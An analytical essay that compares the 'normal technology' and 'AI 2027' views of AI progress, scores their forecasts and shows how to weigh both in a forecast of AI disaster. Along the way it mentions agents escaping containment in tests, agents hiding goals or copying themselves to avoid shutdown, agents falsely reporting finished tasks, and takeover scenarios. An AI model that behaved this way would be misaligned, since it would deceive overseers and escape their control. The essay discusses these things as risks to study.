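Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. Over two days, the participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted an article about what the two camps agreed on, and both revised it until they could sign it. It appeared in November 2025 as the joint Asterisk article.

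Both groups expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people move to other tasks when AI takes one over, and the tasks AI can't yet do limit overall progress, so research speeds up only moderately. Kokotajlo's group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matches top people at most jobs long before it matches them at nearly all. Both groups also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within ten years. It would be better than people at switching to new tasks, so displaced workers could no longer count on finding other work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, or at least stopped being useful.

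The dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI can arrive so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no company can build it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because a system's ability depends partly on its surroundings and it has to learn from the real world at the world's pace. Kokotajlo's group thinks it will more likely than not arrive within a decade, soon after AI automates AI research. The arrival of strong AGI would distinguish the two views almost perfectly, but a government that waited for it would have little time left to prepare. The article acknowledges this problem and mentions joint work on metrics that would tell the two futures apart earlier.

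The Forecasting Research Institute had the same difficulty in its 2023 exercise with skeptics and worried experts. It asked participants to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. In its 2024 report, the institute estimated that the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

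Part of the difficulty is that a sign can matter a great deal to a skeptic and barely narrow the gap in percentage points. A skeptic who started at 0.12 percent and became ten times as worried would be at 1.2 percent, which closes the gap by about 1 percentage point. But the worried group's estimate would then be about 17 times the skeptic's, down from more than 160 times.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the median worried expert gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which suggests looking for signs of how fast change is happening.

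### Scoring the joint article

The two groups did put dates on several shared expectations, and we can compare these with events up to December 2026.

| What both groups expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most benchmarks that existed in 2025 | On course |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Not yet due |
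| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | On course |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo's group now has serious doubts |
| In early 2029, AI will still not discover new science independently | Wrong |

The last expectation failed more than two years early. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Problems. The proof shows that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, if a smooth external force acts on it. It doesn't settle the case with no external force. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 166 pages and cost at least about $15 million in computing. In November, AI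 was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research spooked many people in the industry.

Stressing the word "independently" is a weak defense of the expectation. The Navier–Stokes proof did build on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and people still dispute who deserves credit for the rest. But mathematicians also build on each other's approaches, and Aaronson counts dozens of other longstanding problems that AI has solved. A better defense is that mathematics isn't experimental science, though if the two groups meant experiments, they should have written that.

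Both groups made this mistake, so it is weaker evidence about which of them is right than its fame suggests. They underestimated how fast AI would improve at problems with checkable answers, as did most other forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. The superforecasters' poor result counts against the skeptics' judgment of AI's abilities, since most of the skeptics in the 2023 exercise were superforecasters, but it doesn't test their judgment of what people will do with those abilities.

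Benchmarks are a poor sign for a similar reason. Many that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved, as both groups expected. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between scores and usefulness is large, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while Kokotajlo's group thinks the gap is smaller. So a forecaster would learn more from how long firms take to hand over work to AI after it masters the corresponding benchmark.

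Errands, such as booking a flight, are a better way to tell the two views apart. A human travel agent might book a flight at an inconvenient hour but won't send a client to London instead of Paris. Both groups thought that in 2029 an AI might still get lost on the airline's website, book nothing and then claim that it had booked the flight. Kokotajlo's group thinks developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

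The closest recent evidence comes from a harder task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention by a person, although at one point it lost track of where certain credentials were. This is impressive, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 booking in 100, we would need to see about 300 bookings without a serious mistake.

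### How the *AI 2027* group's forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint article, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, but they later became earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
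| August 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | All of them think 2027 likely |
| November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August figures from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. AI that can do all white-collar work is close to strong AGI, so at least some of the group no longer hold the joint expectation that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

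The main cause of the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's share of this speedup makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. The sign worked as it should, because the group published a probability before the evidence arrived and admitted afterward that its model was wrong. But the group now relies on a model that has just failed and on simple extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

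The group has also graded its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026, and the August update gives 70 to 90 percent. They graded themselves, and an average over many measures can hide the one that matters. The scenario's forecast was too fast for its first year, but the group's later, more cautious model was too slow, so neither mistake is a reason to expect the next forecast to miss in a particular direction.

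Their milestones are also hard to observe. No company will have to choose between its human researchers and its AI ones, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. A forecaster could instead check whether the leading companies are still competing to hire people.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now say

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put their concession about self-improving AI in a footnote. Narayanan gave it more prominence in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. He also said he wasn't losing sleep over that prospect, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

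In November he and Kapoor helped found the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab to study self-improvement, the spread of AI and whatever slows its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to require dramatic changes in institutions, but think the speed of those changes will limit its effects. They also criticize people who point to a bottleneck, such as clinical trials that delay new drugs, without asking whether it could be eased. Reforms that made trials faster would weaken the paper's prediction of slow change, so a forecaster shouldn't treat today's delays as fixed.

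Narayanan and Kapoor had also made two testable predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. AI, they wrote, would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens expected both predictions to be proved wrong.

The prediction about forecasting may already have failed. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He adds that researchers still have to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Whether the prediction has failed depends on what "meaningfully" means. If Narayanan and Kapoor had specified a margin, such as errors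 20 percent smaller than those of a team of five, we could check.

### A test of open-ended research

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped design a better sign. Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a score that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main research question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

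Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed good ideas but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half their model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

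Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the work, and they want people who disagree with them to join the core team next time. Separate evidence from the research group Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains.

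These results are compatible with METR's, since agents can speed up research through many small jobs without being able to run a whole project. But if AI is to replace a company's researchers in 2027, agents should soon start passing shadow evaluations. If agents fail throughout 2027, Kokotajlo's group should lower its estimates. If they pass, Narayanan and Kapoor should raise theirs, though the two could point to their warning that other bottlenecks might appear.

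### Five tests for a break

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier stages of computing, and proposes five tests for whether AI is still developing in familiar ways.

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break | Can we measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly across many fields | Yes |
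| Self-improvement | People still oversee the work | AI materially improves its own training without oversight | Partly, because companies hold most of the data |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Poorly, because nobody knows the true rate of incidents |
| Resources | Computing, energy and data still limit progress | Cheap computing and synthetic data remove the limits | Yes |
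| Absorption | Jobs, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | Partly, because "overwhelms" has no threshold |

The tests we can measure best are worse than others at separating the two views. Kokotajlo's group also expects performance to improve smoothly, so predictable performance is weak evidence for continuity. Scarce chips are weak evidence too, because both camps expect companies to buy as many as they can get.

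The absorption test is more promising with a numerical threshold, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in unemployment among American office workers within 12 months. A recession could cause the same rise, so the test should also require unemployment to rise more in the occupations that use AI most.

Makrehchi prefers to ask how far AI has moved along both paths, rather than which one it is on, and expects mostly manageable effects with a small chance of extreme ones. That may be right, but no test can count against a view that expects both kinds of effect until each has a probability.

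### Moved goalposts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accuses skeptics of naming warning signs and then ignoring them. He recalls that 20 years ago he and his colleagues thought an AI takeover was implausible without plenty of warning. They would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved a Millennium Problem. In his view these things have now happened, and many skeptics respond by naming a new feat that would impress them. Aaronson says he was wrong too, and calls his present position the skeptical one of 2006, updated for the events of 2026.

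He is right that anyone who named such a sign should now change their estimate, or explain why the sign was a bad one. But he is reconstructing what people would have said, and nobody attached probabilities to it. One of the signs has also only partly come true. He imagined agents hacking websites to pursue strange goals of their own, but the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were pursuing the task they had been given. His criticism also doesn't apply well to Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that capabilities would keep improving.

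Skeptics complain, conversely, that no observation can refute the discontinuity view. When they point out that people have long controlled other intelligent beings, or that no company has fired its programmers to buy more chips, proponents answer that a future AI will be different. Proponents can say that superintelligence belongs to no past class of cases, or that enough intelligence can get around any obstacle, and nobody has described the system precisely enough to rule out whatever difference their argument depends on. If no evidence can count against this premise, that could explain why people who know the same facts give such different probabilities.

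The complaint is fair about some arguments, such as "A superintelligence would find a way," which no evidence about present systems could refute. But it is unfair to forecasts that give dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that AI would reach the programming milestone by April 2030, so he would be clearly wrong if it hadn't by then. Lifland's 90 percent date was October 2070, which is much harder to refute. A wide range may be the more honest forecast, but someone who gives one should also say what they expect to see in the next two years.

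The continuity view can be equally hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that a long chain of causes lies between invention and effect, which is compatible with any theorem AI proves and with almost any rate of adoption. They write in their guide that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are therefore better tests of their view than its core claim.

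### Signs to watch until the end of 2028

The signs below meet the three conditions reasonably well. The probabilities are illustrative guesses. Readers who disagree can use their own, provided they write them down before the results arrive.

| Sign | Claim it tests | If continuity is right | If discontinuity is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, the original authors accept at least half the papers in a shadow evaluation of ten or more | Growth of capabilities | 15% | 65% |
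| By the end of 2028, a leading AI company halves its human research staff while spending more on research | Growth of capabilities | 3% | 30% |
| By the end of 2028, Americans use generative AI in at least 20% of work hours | Speed of social change | 10% | 45% |
| By the end of 2028, investigators find an agent, outside any test, pursuing the same unassigned goal across unrelated jobs | Who or what directs AI | 4% | 20% |

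The threshold for work hours falls between two trends. At the recent growth rate of 28 percent a year, the share of work hours would rise from 6.3 percent in mid-2026 to about 12 percent by the end of 2028. At 68 percent a year, the rate needed to reach half by mid-2030, it would rise to about 23 percent by the end of 2028.

The last sign is the most relevant to catastrophe and the hardest to observe, since an agent that hides its goals well would leave investigators nothing to find. Not finding it would therefore be only slightly reassuring.

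Some events that attract far more attention don't help tell the two views apart. An AI proof of another famous theorem is now likely on either view, and a disappointing product launch is about equally likely on both. A chief executive can easily announce that AGI is near, whichever view is true.

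## Combining the two views in one forecast

Signs can change a forecast only if the forecaster already has one. To get one, we can reason from each view separately and combine only the results:

1. Define the outcome, then split the future by how fast AI's capabilities grow and whether existing powers keep control.
2. Estimate the outcome's probability as if the continuity view were true, then as if the discontinuity view were true.
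3. Weight the two estimates by how likely each view is to be true.
4. Change the weights as signs arrive.
5. Keep some weight for "neither" throughout.

### Four futures

The outcome to forecast is an AI disaster by the end of 2030, in which AI causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage within a month. Growth in capabilities counts as fast if strong AGI exists by then. Existing powers count as keeping control if today's governments and companies can still direct and correct AI.

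If growth is gradual and existing powers keep control, AI in 2030 will do more of what it does now, and firms will still be working out how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this future. A disaster could still happen, for instance if criminals used AI to shut down hospitals.

Gradual growth could also end in lost control, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, though a few years is a short time for that.

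If growth is fast and existing powers keep control, a few companies or governments own AI that obeys them and outperforms everyone. They could use it to cure diseases or to crush their opponents. The last possibility is that growth is fast and existing powers lose control. *AI 2027* has one ending in each of these two fast-growth futures.

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* against a sudden jump. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described a loss of control in which AI systems with their own goals would make the decisions. Even an American president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

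The grid simplifies the possibilities, since control could fail in one country and hold in another, or fail for only a week. But it helps readers remember that a disaster is possible in all four futures and see where each view's estimate comes from. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Future in 2030 | Chance if continuity is right | Chance if discontinuity is right | Chance of disaster in that future |
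|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth, control kept | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| Gradual growth, control lost | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Fast growth, control kept | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Fast growth, control lost | 1% | 44% | 70% |

We estimate the chance of disaster under each view by multiplying the chance that view gives each future by the chance of disaster in that future, then adding the results. The continuity view's estimate is 5 percent, more than half of which comes from the most familiar future. The discontinuity view's estimate is 40 percent, about three-quarters of which comes from the future where growth is fast and control is lost.

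### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are also illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives the continuity view a weight of 70 percent and the discontinuity view 30 percent. The forecast is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40, or 15.5 percent.

Surveys offer some support for a weight of about 30 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35 percent, and superforecasters 31.5 percent. The levels match the two views only loosely, because the scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it follows old patterns.

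Now suppose a sign appears that is four times as likely if the discontinuity view is true as if it is false. The easiest way to update is with odds. The odds in favor of the discontinuity view were 30 to 70, and multiplying by four makes them 120 to 70. That gives the view a weight of about 63 percent and raises the forecast to about 27 percent.

If a second sign with the same ratio is independent of the first, the weight rises to about 87 percent and the forecast to about 36 percent. But the second sign may mostly repeat the first. If agents pass a test of open-ended research in March and another group's very similar test in May, the May result adds little to what we knew in April. If the second sign's ratio is therefore only 1.2, the weight becomes about 67 percent and the forecast about 29 percent. A forecaster has to ask how surprising the second sign would be to someone who had already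 seen the first.

The calculation assumes that a sign changes only the weights, but some signs also change the estimates within each view. If investigators found an agent secretly copying itself between companies, someone who still held the continuity view should raise its 5 percent estimate too.

Whatever the weights, the forecast will fall between 5 and 40 percent. If both estimates are badly wrong, careful weighting won't help, so the estimates deserve at least as much thought as the weights.

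#### Why weight the views at all?

Statisticians have a general method for this, called Bayesian model averaging. In a 1999 tutorial, Jennifer Hoeting and colleagues warned that analysts who pick one model and treat it as true become overconfident, because they ignore the chance that they picked the wrong one. Averaging over several models includes that uncertainty in the final estimate.

Research also supports using more than one forecast. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed in 1969 that combining two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could produce smaller errors than either forecast alone. Robert Clemen reviewed about 200 publications on the subject in 1989 and found that combining forecasts generally improved accuracy, and that a simple average often did as well as more complicated methods.

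Most of that research concerns repeated forecasts, which researchers could check against results. No one has a track record of forecasting AI disasters. A forecaster who sees no good reason to prefer either view could follow Clemen and weight them equally, which gives 22.5 percent here.

#### Leaving room for "neither"

When every model on the list is wrong, Bayesian model averaging tends to put nearly all the weight on the least wrong one as data accumulate, a problem that Yuling Yao and colleagues discussed in 2018. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a financial crash halts investment in 2027, and the worst harm of the decade comes from a war over chip factories. Neither view describes that well, but a forecaster who considers only those two has to treat every event as support for one of them.

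Suppose the forecaster holds back 10 percent for "neither" and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, which gives weights of 63, 27 and 10 percent. The forecaster must also guess the probability of disaster under "neither". If the guess is 20 percent, the overall forecast is about 16 percent. If we know nothing about that probability and let the guess range from 0 to 100 percent, the forecast ranges from about 14 to 24 percent, which shows roughly how much the held-back share could matter.

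To update, we also need the probability of each sign if neither view is right. Suppose the first sign has a 10 percent chance if continuity is right, 40 percent if discontinuity is right, and 20 percent if neither is. Suppose also that an independent second sign has the same chances, but that one that mostly repeats the first is only 1.2 times as likely if discontinuity is right as if continuity is, and 1.1 times as likely if neither is right as if continuity is.

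| Stage | Two views only | 10% held back for "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 15.5% | 16% |
| After the first sign | 27% | 26% |
| After an independent second sign | 36% | 34% |
| After a second sign that mostly repeats the first | 29% | 28% |

Holding back 10 percent for the possibility that neither view is right hardly changes these forecasts. It helps mainly when something happens that was very unlikely on both views. Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance on the continuity view, 3 percent on the discontinuity view, and 30 percent if neither is right. If the starting weights are 63 percent on continuity, 27 percent on discontinuity and 10 percent on neither, the event raises the weight on "neither" to about 59 percent. Had that weight started at zero, it would have stayed there, since multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero.

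### Three mistakes

#### Averaging dates

Suppose the discontinuity view expects strong AGI around 2029 and the continuity view expects it around 2061. The average is 2045, but neither view expects strong AGI to arrive then, so it is a poor date to plan around.

We should combine the two views' probabilities for particular deadlines, because a single date doesn't show that the combined forecast has two peaks. If the discontinuity view gives an 80 percent chance of strong AGI by 2033 and the continuity view gives 2 percent, then weighting the first at 30 percent and the second at 70 percent gives a combined chance of about 25 percent. A government can plan for that chance, whereas a plan for 2045 would come much too late if the discontinuity view is right and much too early if the continuity view is right.

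Surveys that publish only a median can hide the same problem, because a median doesn't show whether forecasts have two peaks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and roughly half from their disagreement with each other. This doesn't show that forecasts of AGI have two peaks.

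#### Applying one view to every stage

A harm may depend on what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how well they defend themselves, and the same view may not be right about all three. Recent forecasts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but been right about its economic effects. When Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

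So far, then, the evidence favors more weight on the discontinuity view for capabilities than for effects on the economy. This makes a large difference to some forecasts. Suppose mass unemployment by 2030 requires AI that can do most office work and firms that adopt it quickly. These are the invented chances:

| Stage | If continuity is right | If discontinuity is right | Weight on discontinuity |
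|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Firms then adopt it quickly | 5% | 50% | 20% |

Weighting each stage separately gives a 46 percent chance of capable AI, then a 14 percent chance of quick adoption, or about 6 percent overall. Applying each view to both stages and using the 60 percent weight throughout would instead give about 21 percent. The forecaster has to set the weight for adoption as if capable AI already existed, because the stages aren't independent.

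#### Counting one source several times

Expert warnings that rely on the same evidence should shift a forecast less than warnings based on separate evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives the discontinuity view a weight of 30 percent, and three experts then predict a break with history. Each prediction alone is three times as likely if that view is true as if it is false. If the experts reasoned from separate evidence, the three ratios multiply to 27, and the weight rises to 92 percent. If they all relied on the same study, the combined ratio stays near 3, and the weight rises to only 56 percent.

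Forecasters in this field often rely on the same sources. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and Dwarkesh Patel cites the same estimate. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also cited METR's finding about Anthropic. If METR is wrong, all three views lose some of their support.

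Colleagues may also share information without citing each other. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind with Shane Legg and others, expects AGI within two to three years. Legg's forecast is similar, but the two men have probably seen the same unreleased models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

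Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how much less information experts provide when their errors are correlated. If n experts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), together they provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

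Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of averaging two estimates that rest on separate evidence. Suppose a patient has an even chance of being ill, and two doctors run unrelated tests, each of which alone would raise that chance to 70 percent. Together, the tests raise it to about 84 percent. Averaging the doctors' answers would leave it at 70 percent and ignore the evidence the second test adds.

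### Forecasts from 2026

The current forecasts look wildly inconsistent, partly because they answer different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the median answer was 80 percent. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

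Legg has forecast an easier milestone, "minimal AGI." The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines it as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg had provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65 percent.

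Christiano gave his forecasts about superintelligence and takeover in his Toronto lectures and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI that most of the panel recognizes | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
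| Panel's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | None stated |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Development doesn't slow |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | About a coin flip | Development continues as fast as possible |

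The panel's dates look earlier than they are because they assume AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Including the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers those figures to roughly 20 and 60 percent, and moves the median from 2050 to about 2057.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between Legg and the experts. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2027, full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033, still 17 to 20 years before the experts' median. The panel's definition also excludes a system that a company keeps for its own research, and the AI Futures Project expects the most important system to be used that way at first.

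The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. If the panel answered again now, many members would probably choose earlier dates.

Legg works for a company that would benefit if people expected AGI soon, but he also knows about models the panel hasn't seen. Without evidence, we can't assume that these two considerations cancel out. It would help to know how accurate his earlier short-term forecasts have been.

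Christiano's estimates are fairly consistent. A constant risk of about 21 percent a year adds up to an even chance over three years, which fits his statement that the risk for the next year was significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. If only a superintelligence could take over, and there is a one in three chance of one within a year, his estimates imply that it would take over more than 30 percent of the time. A skeptic can still dispute how soon superintelligence could arrive or how often people would lose control of it.

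Christiano's forecasts can't go straight into the worked example, because a takeover isn't the same as 10,000 deaths. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon afterward, but he would call a takeover a disaster even if everyone survived.

### From a forecast to a decision

For some decisions, we don't need to know which view is right. Suppose the disaster in our example would cost $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth $5 billion if the continuity view is true, $40 billion if the discontinuity view is true, and $15.5 billion on the weighted forecast. Both sides should support it if it costs $2 billion, and neither should if it costs $60 billion. The weights matter only if the price is between $5 billion and $40 billion. At $20 billion, for example, the measure isn't worth buying on the first forecast,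 but it becomes worth buying once the first sign raises its value to about $27 billion.

The cheap group probably includes the audits, incident reports and government expertise that both camps endorsed in Asterisk. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for the American policy research organization RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) use the term "no-regret steps" for measures that can serve as the first foundations of a strategy.

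Other measures are good on one view and harmful on the other. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries would also be able to destroy each other's AI computing power, as nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities. The plan could save everyone if AI is about to escape control. But if AI is more like electricity, countries would be threatening each other's ordinary infrastructure and delaying useful products for more than a decade.

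In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. In that case, they expect its downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate wealth further, and a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who depended on it. Besides resilience, they propose reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

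Invented numbers can illustrate this warning. Suppose licensing only a few companies would cut the chance of disaster from 40 to 25 percent if the discontinuity view is true, but raise it from 5 to 12 percent if the continuity view is true, because fewer people could build defenses. With 70 percent weight on the continuity view and 30 percent on the discontinuity view, the policy raises the forecast slightly, from 15.5 to 15.9 percent. After the first sign increases the weight on the discontinuity view, the policy lowers the forecast from about 27 to 20 percent. The policy reduces risk only if that weight is above about 32 percent.

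The warning's conclusion therefore follows if its premise is true, and the warning is a good reason to demand more evidence for a drastic measure than for a modest one. But it doesn't justify ruling out drastic measures while the discontinuity view has substantial weight. The AI Futures Project's plan also partly avoids the objection, because it would spread AI among dozens of companies.

### When waiting can't be undone

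People who favor early action reply that extinction, unlike a mistaken delay, is permanent. *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), predicts that humans will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and calls for an aggressive policy response before anyone does. It also predicts that AI will go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

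Go is a favorable case for fast progress, because a computer can play millions of practice games at no risk. But if other abilities developed half as quickly, governments would have only about two years to react.

Christiano favors acting early for a different reason. He thinks slowing down later may no longer work, because if a company built a dangerous model and held it back, someone could steal the model or its methods and continue the work. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, though he admits that few people share this view.

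The timing of the sign matters. Suppose a halt would cost $200 billion and would completely prevent our $1 trillion disaster. The halt isn't worth its cost at a forecast of 15.5 percent, but it is at 27 percent, so waiting for the sign seems sensible if a halt could still prevent the whole disaster afterward. If two-fifths of the danger would come before the government could react to the sign, the halt would prevent only about $163 billion in expected losses, so a government that waited would see the sign only when a halt was no longer worth its cost.

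Waiting may also have effects that people can't reverse. If AI would have produced new cancer drugs, a long halt means that people die whom those drugs would have saved. Agencies that governments create for an emergency also often outlast it. These losses are serious, but humanity could recover from most of them, unlike extinction.

*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), another RAND publication, argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry too much risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and then weigh national interests among those that remain. This avoids having to assign a value to extinction, but it still requires a forecast. Every strategy carries at least a tiny risk of catastrophe, so a rule against any risk would forbid everything. Someone has to choose a limit, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million, and estimate whether each strategy exceeds it.

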